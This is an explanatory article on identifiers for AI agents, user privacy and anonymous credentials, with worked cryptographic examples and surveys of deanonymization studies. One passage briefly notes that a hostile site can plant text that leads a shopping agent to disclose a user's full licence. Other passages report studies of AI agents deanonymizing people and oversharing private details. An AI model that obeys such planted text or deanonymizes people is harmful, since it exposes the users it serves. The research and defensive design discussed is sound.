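# Pseudonymity and selective disclosure in proposals for AI agent identification

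## What an agent ID contains and how it can expose the user

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in the world, such as purchases or bookings, with little supervision. A bank or website that deals with an agent often cannot tell which agent it is or who is responsible for it. Agent IDs are a proposed remedy. An agent ID identifies one running copy of an agent (an instance) and contains or links to facts about that instance. Each fact is called an attribute, such as "over 18" or "passed this safety test". Because an agent usually acts for somebody, an ID that describes the agent can easily describe its user too. Cryptographic tools can prove one fact about a person while hiding the rest, and the proposals differ considerably in how far they use these tools.

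Suppose Alice asks her agent to buy two tickets for a concert. The venue admits only people over 18, and the seller limits each buyer to four tickets. The agent runs on the servers of its deployer, the company that operates it for Alice and many other users. When the agent reaches the seller's website, it presents an ID.

| What the seller has to settle | What is enough | What a careless ID adds |
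|---|---|---|
| Is the buyer old enough? | "Over 18", from a source the seller trusts | A date of birth or a passport scan |
| Has this buyer already bought four tickets? | A way to recognise the same buyer again for this concert | A name or number that also works at other shops |
| Will the payment go through? | Confirmation from the payment service | A home address and past purchases |
| Who answers if the agent misbehaves? | A contact at the deployer, who can find the user | Alice's legal name |
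| Is the agent safe to deal with? | The result of a test | The agent's instructions and memory |

The seller can check Alice's age once and forget it, but to enforce the ticket limit, the seller must recognise when the same person comes back, perhaps with a different agent.

### The framework of "IDs for AI Systems"

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, define an ID as a container for an identifier and attributes. The identifier is a unique string that refers to one instance, which is roughly a chat session with one user and one history of interaction. They assign IDs at this level because two copies of the same system can behave quite differently, for example when an attacker has hijacked one. If a user regenerates a reply, the new branch counts as a new instance. They tentatively suggest that the deployer keep the old ID when a user reloads a saved session, since earlier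 incidents may help explain later behaviour.

Attributes can describe an instance's behaviour (past incidents), its properties (test results), its context (the instructions it runs under, its memory) or its relationships to other instances. Chan and colleagues propose that deployers start with documentation of the system, a database of incidents, and the IDs of the instances that created this one (its ancestors) and those it has created (its descendants). This set leaves out the user's identity, which Chan and colleagues think may belong in an ID only where the stakes are high, such as when a company connects an AI system to critical infrastructure.

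Primary parties, such as the ticket seller, the user or another agent, receive the ID during an interaction. Secondary parties, such as auditors and regulators, get it from a primary party or from records. A data breach can make the general public a secondary party.

An ID is of little use if anyone can forge it. Under the proposal, an ID is verifiable if the recipient can establish that nobody altered it in transit, that its claimed author wrote it, and that it belongs to the instance presenting it. Encrypted connections protect against alteration, and digital signatures confirm authorship. To tie the ID to the instance, the proposal suggests existing standards that bind a claim of origin to a piece of content. The recipient still has to trust the author, because these checks don't show that the attributes in the ID are true.

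They describe three uses:

- **Shutdown.** An agent malfunctions and floods several websites with spam. The websites report its ID to the deployer, who stops it. Each site could simply block the agent's access key, but the key would not identify the agent to the next site.
- **Certification.** A trusted third party checks an agent's history for hidden malicious instructions and adds a certificate to its ID. Another user sees the certificate and goes ahead. The checker, however, reads the whole history.
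- **Investigation.** A user's agent creates sub-agents that make scam calls. Police follow the links from each sub-agent's ID back to the original agent and its user. The authors concede that tracing internet addresses might reach the same result, only more slowly.

In the first and third of these, the ID is useful because different parties can recognise the same agent, or the same family of agents, but this also puts Alice's privacy at risk.

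The paper briefly discusses selective disclosure, which means showing some attributes while withholding others, and gives two examples. If an ID includes the user's identity, perhaps only government authorities should have access to it. An agent's instructions may also mix private information with something the other party ought to know, such as whether the instructions contain an attempt to disable the system's safeguards. Whoever implements the ID could hide attributes from some parties, or process them to reveal only the relevant part. For methods, the paper cites other work, including the draft web standard for verifiable credentials. It does not specify a cryptographic protocol, who would sign each attribute, or how an agent would prove one attribute while concealing the others. It also warns that a party who has learned the user's identity can pass it on.

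### Anonymity, pseudonymity and unlinkability

Alice is anonymous to the seller if the seller cannot tell her apart from the other people who might have sent the same request. Those people are her anonymity set, which hides her well if it contains every adult with a ticketing account but poorly if it contains three people. She is pseudonymous if she uses a lasting name that does not by itself reveal her legal identity. Two of her purchases are unlinkable if nobody can tell that the same person made them. A pseudonym hides who Alice is, but everything she does under it is still linked.

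Unlinkability comes in degrees. In *The End Of Universal Lifelong Identifiers*, Palakodety (2025) describes numbers such as the US Social Security number, which a person keeps for life and gives to many institutions, as "universal join keys" because anyone who holds two databases can use them to match the rows. Palakodety calls for identifiers that differ from service to service, and also for the option of making two visits to the same service unlinkable. The first kind is a site-specific pseudonym, which stays the same at one service and matches nothing elsewhere. It would be enough to enforce Alice's ticket limit, provided she could not obtain a second one from the same seller. It would reveal slightly more than the seller needs, since her purchases for different concerts could still be linked.

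By these definitions an instance identifier is a pseudonym. Chan and colleagues note that the string alone would reveal nothing about the user, but how well it protects the user's privacy depends largely on how long it lasts. If Alice opens a new session, buys her tickets and closes it, the identifier covers one purchase and is close to anonymous. If she keeps one assistant running for a year, the ticket seller, the pharmacy and the dating site all receive the same string. They can then use it as a join key to link their records about her, much like the numbers Palakodety wants to abolish.

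Starting a new instance for every errand doesn't keep the user's activities separate if the IDs carry ancestor links that the services can read. Suppose her main assistant creates one sub-agent for the tickets and another for the pharmacy. Each has a new identifier, but both IDs name the same parent, so the seller and the pharmacy can match their records. If any of these instances reveals her name, for example by filling in a delivery form, the links connect that name to the others. The scam investigation depends on these same links. However, the paper acknowledges that a user can evade them by copying the contents of an old session into a new one by hand. Detecting this would require comparing the inputs of a user's different instances, which the paper considers too invasive for anything but high-stakes settings.

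### Where the user shows through

Incident reports are the most obvious way an agent ID can expose its user. If Alice's agent sent a malformed order, the report may state when this happened and what the agent was doing, and Chan and colleagues warn that such details could help a third party identify her. The deployer's records could also expose her. A deployer that can find the user behind an ID presumably keeps a table matching IDs to accounts, and a thief could steal that table or an overreaching government could demand it.

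Services can track users without a theft or an order by recording the agent IDs they encounter and comparing their records, just as advertisers use cookies to follow a browser across websites. Agent IDs also raise a concern that cookies do not raise in the same form. A business or political campaign that knows what an agent's user tends to want can try to influence the agent, which may then choose products or news on the user's behalf.

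There is also pressure for IDs to include more information. If a pattern of activity is associated with fraud, services will want IDs to show it, and they may begin to rank users by it and refuse some of them unfairly. Alice could decline to present an ID, and the authors recommend that services continue to admit agents without one, perhaps at a slower rate. But the authors also foresee networks of agents that deal only with agents that have IDs, which may leave users little choice.

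The earlier paper *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that if agents stand in for people in many activities, information about the agents may amount to information about their users. It may even be easier to collect. When Alice phoned the box office and walked to the pharmacy herself, no single company observed both errands, but her deployer now handles both. The paper concludes that data collection should be limited according to the risk of the activity and that access to the records should be restricted.

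Two experiments support this, though neither involves an ID. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) tested what an internet provider could infer from seeing which sites an agent contacts and when, but none of the content. A research agent visits 70 to 140 domains for a single question, and from that trail the attack recovered over 73% of the functional and domain content of users' requests. Over several sessions, it inferred up to 19 of 32 personal traits. The personas were synthetic, and the attack assumes that the user has no VPN or similar protection.

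The second experiment is closer to Alice's case. *SPILLage* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) sent shopping agents to Amazon and eBay with requests that mixed relevant and irrelevant facts, for instance that a buyer of glucose test strips was divorced. Over 1,080 runs, the agents regularly revealed the irrelevant facts, about five times as often through clicks and navigation as through typed text. Telling the agents to be discreet did not solve the problem. Deleting the irrelevant facts beforehand helped, and it raised the rate of completed tasks by up to 17.9%. The rates may not carry over to current agents, because the agents ran on OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025, which are now several generations old, and the researchers had deliberately filled the requests with private detail. But the seller can still learn about Alice from what her agent does, however little her ID states.

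### How well a pseudonym holds

Language models with web search have made it much easier to identify a person from a collection of details. A skilled investigator might once have needed hours for each person. The details described above therefore pose a greater risk to users than they used to. The studies below examine people's writing, not agent IDs, so they apply to IDs by analogy. The analogy is close where an ID leads to text, such as an incident report or an agent's memory, and looser where it leads only to a list of purchases.

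Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published 1,250 interviews about AI at work with some details removed. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) had a model search for the publications mentioned in 24 of the interviews with scientists. It found the right publication for six of them, at less than $0.50 and about four minutes per attempt. In some cases the publication was a thesis with a single author, so only one person could have been the interviewee. But Li had to judge the matches by hand, since nobody outside Anthropic had a list of the true names.

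Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, avoided this problem by studying people who were not hiding. They collected 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked their own LinkedIn profiles, removed names and links, and asked an agent to identify each person. It identified 226 correctly (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each search cost between $1 and $4. People who link to their LinkedIn profiles are probably easier to find than people who want to stay hidden, as the authors acknowledge, so the 67% is likely too high for people who want to stay hidden.

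Two of their further results are relevant to long-lived agents. They split Reddit users' activity between different film forums and tried to match the halves. With the attack set so that 90% of its matches were correct, it found 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more, so a pseudonym gives less protection the more it is used. They also split users' Reddit histories into two parts a year apart, as if each person had dropped one account and later opened another. Among 10,000 candidates, the attack still matched about a third of users, with 99% of its matches correct. If agents leave comparably rich traces, giving Alice's agent a new identifier every so often will help less than one might expect.

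Removing the user's name from text that an ID points to, such as an incident report, looks like weak protection. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tested whether models could identify real people from 822 synthetic interviews built from public facts about them, so the right answer was always known. The five best of fifteen model configurations identified 47 to 48% of them. Three models with openly available weights identified 15 to 28% without web search, using only what they had learned in training. The researchers then masked names and similar entities in 143 interviews that at least one configuration had solved. Average success fell only from 75.1% to 62.0%, and at least one model still succeeded on 85.3% of the interviews. People are mostly identifiable from ordinary phrasing, such as a job mentioned together with a project and a span of years. Everyone in the sample had an unusually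 public profile, and Wen and Li warn against reading the figures as the risk for the general population.

The party best placed to recognise Alice may be the company whose model her agent runs on. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of services that remove the user's name and internet address before forwarding requests to such a company. The company still reads the text and can compare it with past conversations of customers it knows. In the study's simulation, the company correctly linked at least one conversation for 50 to 75% of the known users of coding agents, and for up to about 10% of ordinary chat users, while wrongly matching no more than 10% of the people it had never seen. The coding figure comes from only about 30 users. Rewriting the text to disguise its style made almost no difference. A deployer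 that deleted its table of IDs and accounts could therefore perhaps still rebuild part of it from the conversations.

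## Credentials that prove one attribute and hide the rest

In the 1980s privacy researchers worried about records from payment cards and telephone exchanges, but the problem was much like Alice's. Chaum (1985), in *Security without Identification*, proposed that people use a different pseudonym with every organisation, each created at random by their own pocket computer. Organisations would still want to know things about their customers, so a person needed a way to show one organisation a statement signed by another, under a new name, without letting the two match their records. Such a statement is called a credential. The issuer signs it, the holder keeps it, and the verifier checks it. When Alice buys her tickets, the issuer might be the office that gave her a driving licence, and the verifier is the ticket seller.

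### Blind signatures

Chaum started with the blind signature, which lets an issuer sign a message without seeing it. He had introduced it for electronic payments in *Blind Signatures for Untraceable Payments* (1983), and he supplied the first workable functions in *Blind Signature System* (1984). His analogy is an envelope lined with carbon paper. Alice seals a slip of paper inside, the issuer stamps the outside, and the carbon paper transfers the stamp to the slip.

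The arithmetic uses RSA, a signature method with two public numbers, n and e, and a private number d. The issuer signs a message m by computing m^d mod n, which is the remainder after dividing m^d by n. Anybody can check the signature by raising it to the power e, which gives m back. With n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7 (far too small for real use), a blind signature works like this:

1. Alice picks the message 5 and a secret blinding factor, 2. She computes 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves 7 when divided by 33, and sends the 7.
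2. The issuer computes 7⁷ mod 33 = 28 and returns it.
3. Alice divides 28 by her blinding factor and gets 14.
4. A verifier computes 14³ mod 33 = 5, so 14 is a valid signature on 5.

The division works because signing undoes the cubing: the 2³ that Alice multiplied in comes back as a plain 2.

The issuer has seen 7 and 28, and the verifier sees 5 and 14. Pooling these numbers does not help them link the signature to the request. Suppose another customer shows the message 10, whose signature is also 10. A blinding factor of 16 would have turned that 10 into the same 7, so the request could equally have come from that customer. For any signature that turns up, exactly one blinding factor connects it with a given request, and all the factors were equally likely, so no amount of computing power can identify the right match from these numbers. Timing can still reveal the link if Alice uses her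 signature a second after collecting it, so Chaum's payment system lets people hold signed notes for a while.

Since the issuer can't read what it signs, the key has to indicate what the signature means. Chaum's bank has a different key for each note amount, and a licensing office could keep one for "over 18". Anyone could forge a signed message by choosing the signature 14 first, cubing it, and presenting 5 as the message. To prevent this, Chaum's bank accepts only numbers whose second half repeats the first, which a forger is very unlikely to produce this way. The bank also keeps a list of the notes it has accepted, so that no one can spend a copied number twice.

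Single-use tokens of this kind are still used, for instance in Privacy Pass, a system for getting past anti-bot checks. *Anonymous credentials*, a 2026 primer on the blog Cryptography Engineering, points out two drawbacks. A user who visits many sites may need thousands of tokens a day, and each token carries very little information. A user who had to show that she is over 18, lives in the country and holds a student card would need a separate token for each fact or an issuer with a key for that exact combination.

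### Signatures on many attributes

In 2002, Camenisch and Lysyanskaya's *A Signature Scheme with Efficient Protocols* described a signature that covers a list of attributes and lets its holder prove she has it without showing it. General methods could already do this for any signature, but the prover had to write the entire signature check as a circuit of logic gates, which was too slow to be practical at the time.

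The issuer publishes a number n, the product of two large secret primes, together with further numbers a₁ to a_L (one per attribute), b and c. To sign the attributes m₁ to m_L, it picks a random prime e and a random number s, and computes v such that

`v^e = a₁^m₁ · a₂^m₂ · … · a_L^m_L · b^s · c (mod n)`

The signature is the triple (e, s, v). To find v, the issuer has to take an e-th root modulo n, which is easy for someone who knows the two prime factors of n. The scheme relies on the strong RSA assumption that nobody else, given n and a number u, can feasibly find any v and any e greater than 1 with v^e = u (mod n).

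Suppose Alice's licence has four attributes: a secret number that only she knows (m₁), her name (m₂), her date of birth (m₃) and "over 18", which the office writes as m₄ = 1. Alice sends the secret number hidden by a random factor, so the office can sign it without seeing it. The office multiplies in the other three attributes before taking the root.

If Alice showed the triple itself, every verifier would receive the same three numbers and could use them to match records about her. To disguise it, she can choose a random r and compute v′ = v·b^r and s′ = s + er. Raising v′ to the power e gives v^e·b^(er), which is what the equation requires when s′ replaces s, so the new triple is a valid signature on the same attributes. But e is unchanged, and Alpár (2014) notes in *Cryptography fact sheet about Idemix’s basic proof techniques*, a summary of the mathematics in IBM's credential software,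 that e alone would link two uses. Alice therefore sends only v′ and proves that she knows the remaining numbers.

She does this with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The simplest example is Schnorr's proof that someone knows a secret exponent. If Alice's secret is x = 7, for instance, her public value could be h = 2⁷ mod 23 = 13.

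1. Alice picks a random number w = 4 and sends t = 2⁴ = 16.
2. The verifier replies with a random challenge, k = 3.
3. Alice answers with z = kx + w = 25, which she may shorten to 3, because the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps modulo 23.
4. The verifier checks that 2^z equals t·h^k. Both sides come to 8.

Someone who could answer two different challenges after sending the same t could subtract the answers and work out x. A cheat who doesn't know x can therefore succeed only by guessing the challenge in advance. The answer z reveals nothing about x because the random w masks it. Anybody can fabricate a perfect record of such an exchange by choosing z and the challenge k first and computing t from them, so a record cannot contain information about x. To avoid the back-and-forth, Alice's software can compute the challenge as a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of t and a fresh number from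 the verifier. The fresh number also stops anyone from replaying the proof later.

For the ticket purchase, Alice reveals m₄ = 1 and hides everything else. She rearranges the signature equation so that what the seller knows stands on the left:

`a₄ · c = v′^e · a₁^(−m₁) · a₂^(−m₂) · a₃^(−m₃) · b^(−s′) (mod n)`

The seller calculates the left side. Alice uses Schnorr's method, with five exponents instead of one, to prove that she knows e, m₁, m₂, m₃ and s′. She also proves that e lies in the permitted range. Her agent sends the seller both proofs in a single message. The seller learns that the licensing office has certified some holder as over 18, and the office could not identify Alice even if it saw the proofs. If the licence contained only a date of birth, she could instead prove that the hidden date falls before a certain day, because Camenisch and Lysyanskaya's scheme also supports proofs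 that a hidden number lies in an interval. An anonymous credential is one that its holder can use in this way without anyone identifying her or linking her uses.

### Names that work at one site only

For the ticket limit, Alice also needs a site-specific pseudonym that she cannot swap for a second one. Kalos and Bernstein (2026), in *BBS per Verifier Linkability*, compute one from the secret number in the holder's credential and the name of the context in which she uses it. In its simplest form,

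`pseudonym = secret × H(context)`

where H turns the name into a point on an elliptic curve, a kind of group in which multiplying by a secret is easy and recovering the secret is believed infeasible. The same secret and context always give the same pseudonym. Alice also proves in zero knowledge that she used the secret the issuer signed, so she cannot invent a new one when she reaches the limit.

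The context can be narrower than a site. If the seller uses its own name plus the name of the concert, it can count Alice's tickets for that concert without linking them to her tickets for the next one. Several shops can also agree on one context name, and they will then all see the same pseudonym, so Alice's software should check whose context name it is using.

The ticket limit holds only if each person gets one credential. Chaum had already suggested an "is-a-person" organisation that would check a thumbprint before signing. In Kalos and Bernstein's scheme, the holder and the issuer each contribute part of the secret, but only the holder learns the whole secret. When Alice's credential expires, the issuer can reuse its part so that she keeps her old pseudonyms. If it chooses a new part instead, she gets a new pseudonym and four more tickets.

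### Two ways of securing a verifiable credential

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) defines a common format for such documents in its Verifiable Credentials Data Model 2.0, which became a finished standard in May 2025. A verifiable credential contains claims about a subject and names the issuer. The model does not specify a signing method, and whether two sites can link Alice's visits depends on which method is used.

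One method, SD-JWT, uses salted hashes. For each attribute, the issuer draws a random number (the salt), hashes it together with the attribute, and signs the list of hashes. Alice receives the signed list and all the salts and attributes. To prove that she is over 18, she hands over the list plus the salt and value for that one attribute, and the seller checks that they produce one of the signed hashes. Without the salts, the seller could work out her date of birth by hashing all of the roughly 36,500 dates in a century and seeing which one matched.

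SD-JWT hides the other attributes, but every seller receives the same signature and hashes. An issuer can work around this by signing a batch of perhaps fifty copies with fresh salts, each for Alice to use once. Two sellers then receive no signature or hash in common. But the issuer has seen all fifty signatures, so a seller that shares its records with the issuer can find out which customer was Alice.

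The other method is BBS, a signature scheme named after the cryptographers Boneh, Boyen and Shacham. It does the same job as a Camenisch–Lysyanskaya signature, but on elliptic curves. The issuer multiplies each attribute by a public point assigned to that attribute, adds up the results, and divides the sum by a number that depends on the issuer's secret key, whereas the older scheme takes a root. Looker, Kalos and colleagues (2026) state in *The BBS Signature Scheme* that the scheme's proofs are unlinkable even if verifiers and the issuer work together, but they add that this covers only the proof itself. A disclosed attribute that few people share can still give the holder away, as can the number of attributes in the credential or an identifying header added by the issuer. Alice's anonymity set also cannot be larger than the group of people with credentials from the same issuer.

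Salted hashes are further along as a standard than BBS. The Internet Engineering Task Force published SD-JWT, which uses salted hashes, as RFC 9901 in November 2025, while BBS is still a draft. The January 2026 version of BBS had an expiry date of 12 July, and the companion drafts on pseudonyms and blind issuance date from late June. *BBS and Modular Sub-proofs with JSON Web Proofs* (Bormann, 2026) proposes a credential format that would add range proofs, so that a holder could prove her age without revealing her date of birth. A deployer that wants a settled standard today will therefore probably choose salted hashes, even though they let issuers and sites work together to track users.

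### What a proof costs in 2026

The cryptographer Tessaro, who helped shorten the BBS signature, distinguishes signatures designed for selective disclosure, which are lightweight but inflexible, from general zero-knowledge proofs, which work with any credential but are slow and complex. A BBS proof on the usual curve takes 272 bytes plus 32 for each hidden value, according to the formula in Kalos and Bernstein's draft, so a proof with ten hidden values takes about 600 bytes. But the issuer has to adopt BBS first, and licensing offices already sign their documents in other ways.

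General proofs have become much faster since 2002. Microsoft's *Vega* proves facts from a mobile driving licence exactly as the licensing office issued it. Microsoft reports that it proves age from a typical licence of about 2 kilobytes in 92 milliseconds on an ordinary client device. The proof is 108 kilobytes and takes the verifier 23 milliseconds to check. For smaller credentials, the proving time falls to 62 milliseconds. *Vega* needs no trusted setup, a preparatory step in which someone must generate secret values honestly and then destroy them.

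Hashing takes the most computation. The office's signature covers a hash of the whole licence, so the proof must show that the hidden bytes produce that hash. The standard hash function, SHA-256, applies the same operation to one 64-byte block after another, 30 times for a typical licence. Vega combines these 30 steps into one and proves that single step, along with the signature and the age check. It also stores the work that does not change between uses and refreshes it with new randomness each time, so that nobody can link two proofs.

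Microsoft envisions Alice's phone generating the proof and tying it to her agent's session, so that the agent carries the proof without holding the licence. To stop a thief from using a copied licence, a chip in the phone signs a fresh number from the verifier, and the proof includes a check of that signature. An agent running overnight on its deployer's servers would therefore need Alice's phone to respond whenever a site checked her age. The site would learn only that a phone with an adult's licence had responded, so a teenager's agent could pass the check with the help of an older brother's phone.

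Cryptography Engineering describes this reliance on phone chips as fragile, because the quality of the chips varies widely across hundreds of millions of Android phones. If someone extracts a single credential, any number of people can use copies of it, and sites cannot detect the copying because they cannot link one use to another. A site-specific pseudonym would limit the damage. All the copies contain the same secret, so they would look like one buyer to the ticket seller.

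### Requests, agents and broken assumptions

Selective disclosure allows a customer to withhold her date of birth, but a seller can refuse to serve her unless she reveals it. Chaum complained in 1985 about forms that required far more information than necessary, and verifiers now have stronger reasons to ask for it. According to Cryptography Engineering, laws in 25 US states and at least a dozen countries require sites to check ages, and sites funded by advertising have a large financial incentive to keep the identity data they collect. Good credentials could make this worse, because a signed date of birth takes a fraction of a second to supply and is reliable, unlike one that a customer types into a form and can falsify.

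If a language model decides what an agent discloses, the agent may reveal too much. The shopping agents that Roh and colleagues tested overshared even when told to be discreet. A hostile site can also plant text that gets the agent to show the whole licence. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that zero-knowledge proofs cannot reveal whether somebody has manipulated the reasoning of the agent that presents them. It seems safer to keep the credential away from the model, as Microsoft suggests, and let ordinary software on the phone apply a fixed rule, such as proving "over 18" to ticket sellers and never sending the date of birth. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) suggests separate credentials for an assistant's work and private roles, which would also limit how much a manipulated agent could give away.

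The mathematics could fail too, which would make forgery a greater risk than exposure. Someone who factored an issuer's n could forge Camenisch–Lysyanskaya credentials, and someone with a large quantum computer could forge BBS credentials. Neither could read Alice's name from her old proofs, because the random values hide it no matter how much computing power the attacker has. Looker and colleagues confirm this for BBS proofs even against a quantum computer. Pseudonyms are weaker, because an attacker who could recover the secret from one of them could compute all the others. Kalos and Bernstein therefore allow a holder to combine several secrets. With ten secrets, even such an attacker could not link a set of ten or fewer pseudonyms.

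Two sets of results from November 2026, both found with AI, bear on these assumptions. Digg reported that early that month Google DeepMind announced two weaknesses in old 1024-bit RSA, one of which concerns factoring such keys in bulk. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya considered a 1024-bit n secure in 2002, but an issuer that still uses one should replace it. IBM's software had moved to 2048 bits by Alpár's 2014 summary, and the announcement did not concern keys of that length.

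On 30 November, Anthropic published results that one of its Claude models had found on lattices, the basis of many schemes meant to resist quantum computers. The main result is a much faster quantum algorithm for certain problems on structured lattices. None of the credentials described above relies on lattices, so their security is unchanged, but the result matters for their successors. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026), found that the attack does not break ML-DSA, the US standard for lattice signatures, though it expects the attack to improve. An issuer of SD-JWTs could therefore switch to ML-DSA and keep the salted hashes as they are. BBS has no such simple replacement. Many proposed replacements use structured lattices, and cryptographers will have to check each one against the new algorithm.

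## Linking an agent to a responsible person without publishing the name

A proof of age does not help anyone who loses money when a purchase goes wrong. Suppose Alice's agent buys four concert tickets, resells three online and never delivers them. The three buyers cannot sue the agent, because the law does not treat it as a person, so they need to seek their money from Alice or from a company that accepts responsibility for her.

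*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes identity binding. Someone authenticates a legal identity, for instance by checking a passport, and then links it to an agent or its actions. The identity may be a company's, and several parties may share responsibility. If an employee's agent causes harm, for example, the manager who reviews its work and the firm may have to answer for it too.

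An identity can be bound to an agent without being published. Anyone can read a car's number plate, for example, but the owner's name is in a registry. Chan and colleagues suggest that only authorised parties might see the name, such as when they need it for legal action. Another option they suggest is that whoever is dealing with the agent might learn only that a real person is responsible.

Many services already authenticate people. Banks have to check who their customers are, and websites let visitors log in with an account from another company. Linking an agent to a person is harder. If the person's name is attached to the agent's output as metadata, anyone who receives the output can read the name, and a dishonest user can remove it. The four designs below avoid these problems in different ways. In the table, the issuer is whoever vouches for Alice.

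| Design | What the seller learns | What the issuer learns | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intermediary holds the name | A reference number, and that somebody answers for the agent | Alice's name, and which sellers ask about her | Her name, after showing a need for it |
| A login provider vouches for Alice and her agent | An account identifier, perhaps her name or email, and what she authorised | Her account details and the services her agent logs in to | Her account details and a trail of logins |
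| A credential proves she is a real person | A pseudonym for this seller only | That she holds a credential, but not where she uses it | Nothing from the credential that leads to her |
| The credential comes with an encrypted identity | That the credential is valid, plus a value the seller cannot read | That she holds a credential, but not where she uses it | Her identity, if a named authority decrypts it |

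### Intermediaries and login providers

An intermediary would take Alice's name once and give her agent a reference number to show to sellers. If the three buyers complained, they could ask the intermediary to reveal her name or to use it on their behalf, perhaps by forwarding a legal notice. Chan and colleagues compare this to internet providers, which can hand over customer details in a criminal investigation. Chan and colleagues leave open who should be able to make such requests and under what conditions.

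*Visibility into AI Agents*, the earlier paper by Chan and colleagues, offers part of an answer, although it covers records of agents' activity in general. It varies access in two ways. Records can be aggregated into statistics, stripped of identities or left identifiable. A party may also see all the records, only those that match an approved search, or only those it has given a compelling reason to see. Each party should get the minimum it needs for a legitimate purpose. A regulator studying ticket resale by agents would therefore get totals, while police investigating Alice's agent would get one name after showing a compelling need or persuading an independent adjudicator.

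Some regulators routinely need names. The US commodities regulator collects identifying information on traders above a certain volume so it can combine each trader's accounts at different brokers. The middle tier, records without names, also looks weaker than it did in 2024, because language models have become good at identifying the people such records describe.

The intermediary could enforce the ticket limit by giving the seller the same number whenever Alice returns. It should give other shops different numbers so that sellers can't match their records. But its list of names is still as exposed to theft and government demands as a deployer's table of IDs and accounts. As a partial safeguard, the *Visibility* paper suggests data trusts, in which users or their representatives decide how others may use the data.

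South and colleagues start from OpenID Connect, a protocol that lets people log in to one site with an account from another, such as Google. Their scheme for delegating authority to an agent uses three tokens, which are small signed files:

1. Alice logs in to her provider, which issues an ID token containing information about her.
2. She registers her agent with the provider. An agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its capabilities and limits.
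3. She signs a delegation token that refers to the other two, for example by including a hash of each. It sets out what the agent may do and when the permission expires.

The seller can check that the tokens are valid and that Alice authorised this agent to buy tickets. This is much better evidence than the agent's own written claim to represent her. However, the protocol lets the seller present the ID token to the provider and get more information about the user. The provider can also follow the agent from service to service, because it handles the logins.

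South and colleagues mention site-specific pseudonyms as a possible remedy, though these would make the system more complex. The pseudonyms would stop shops from matching account identifiers, but a provider that assigns them would still know which ones are Alice's. She would also need a new delegation token for each shop, signed with a different key, because a repeated hash or public key would still link her purchases.

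South and colleagues' alternative uses verifiable credentials, so no central provider has to handle each login. They consider this inherently more private, but it takes more work to build. OpenID Connect already has well-tested software for renewing tokens, cancelling them and restricting them to one recipient. Developers would have to reproduce all this for credentials at scale, and each check might require a new signature verification or a lookup in a shared ledger.

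They expect many organisations to combine the two, for instance by placing a credential inside the agent-ID token. This would let a company keep its existing login system, but the login provider would still see which services the agent visits. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, an October 2025 white paper from the OpenID Foundation, also favoured explicit delegation, which lets services tell an agent from its user, over having agents log in as the user.

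### Credentials that keep the name out of the transaction

A personhood credential shows that its holder is a real person and reveals nothing else about her. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) requires that an issuer give each person at most one credential and that the holder appear under a different pseudonym at each service. Nobody should be able to link these pseudonyms, even if the issuer and all the services pool their records. For example, a state could offer one credential to everybody with a tax number. It would know that Alice had collected hers but not that she had used it to buy concert tickets.

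Adler and colleagues list ticket scalping among the abuses that such credentials could reduce. If Alice came back with a second agent, the seller would see the same pseudonym and count her earlier tickets. The seller would still need a separate proof that she is over 18. On an auction site, the same mechanism would expose a buyer who sends several agents to make low offers, hoping to convince the owner that an item is worth little.

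Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single institution can decide who takes part in online life, but this loosens the limit. If the ticket seller accepts credentials from three issuers, a fan could get one from each and buy twelve tickets. Accepting only one issuer would prevent this but turn away everyone without that issuer's credential. About 850 million people have no official identification, so a scheme based on government documents would exclude many of them.

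People could also lend or sell their credentials. Adler and colleagues recommend that credentials expire or that holders regularly prove they still have the right to them. They warn of "authentication farms", where people would verify accounts and then hand them to bots.

The three buyers would get little help from a personhood credential (PHC). The seller could refuse to deal with Alice's pseudonym again, but the buyers could not sue a pseudonym. Adler and colleagues acknowledge in a note that many proposals for holding people liable for their agents depend on the victim being able to identify the person responsible, "which a PHC alone does not achieve". An investigator who went to the issuer could get at most a list of everyone with a credential. The payment or the delivery address might still lead to Alice, as it would today.

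Camenisch and Lysyanskaya's 2001 paper, *An Efficient System for Non-transferable Anonymous Credentials with Optional Anonymity Revocation*, describes a system for such disputes. A designated authority can recover the identity behind an anonymous transaction. When Alice's agent buys the tickets, her software uses the authority's public key to encrypt an identifier that leads to her registration. It also proves in zero knowledge that the encrypted identifier belongs to the holder of the credential. Without this proof, Alice could encrypt a stranger's identifier or a meaningless number.

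The seller keeps the encrypted value but cannot read it. If the three buyers complain, the police can take the encrypted value to the authority, which decrypts it if the agreed conditions are met. The authority does not need to see anything about undisputed purchases. For the ticket limit, Alice's software would add a site-specific pseudonym.

This seems the best fit for Alice's case, but it relies heavily on one key. Anyone who steals that key, or can force the authority to use it, can identify the buyer behind every encrypted value that sellers have kept. Splitting the key among several organisations would help, because an attacker would have to compromise more than one.

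The encryption may also fail with time, unlike Alice's credential proofs, which would still hide her name. A large quantum computer could break the encryption methods that were standard in 2001. Sellers should therefore delete the encrypted values once the period for complaints has passed.

### What researchers built in 2025 and 2026

Recent systems that bind agents to people do more to make the link hard to deny than to keep it private. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) criticises South and colleagues' scheme for relying on central providers and on keys. A signature shows only that the signer holds the key, so someone who stole it could run a different program under the agent's name. The paper's prototype, BAID, therefore treats the program as part of the agent's identity.

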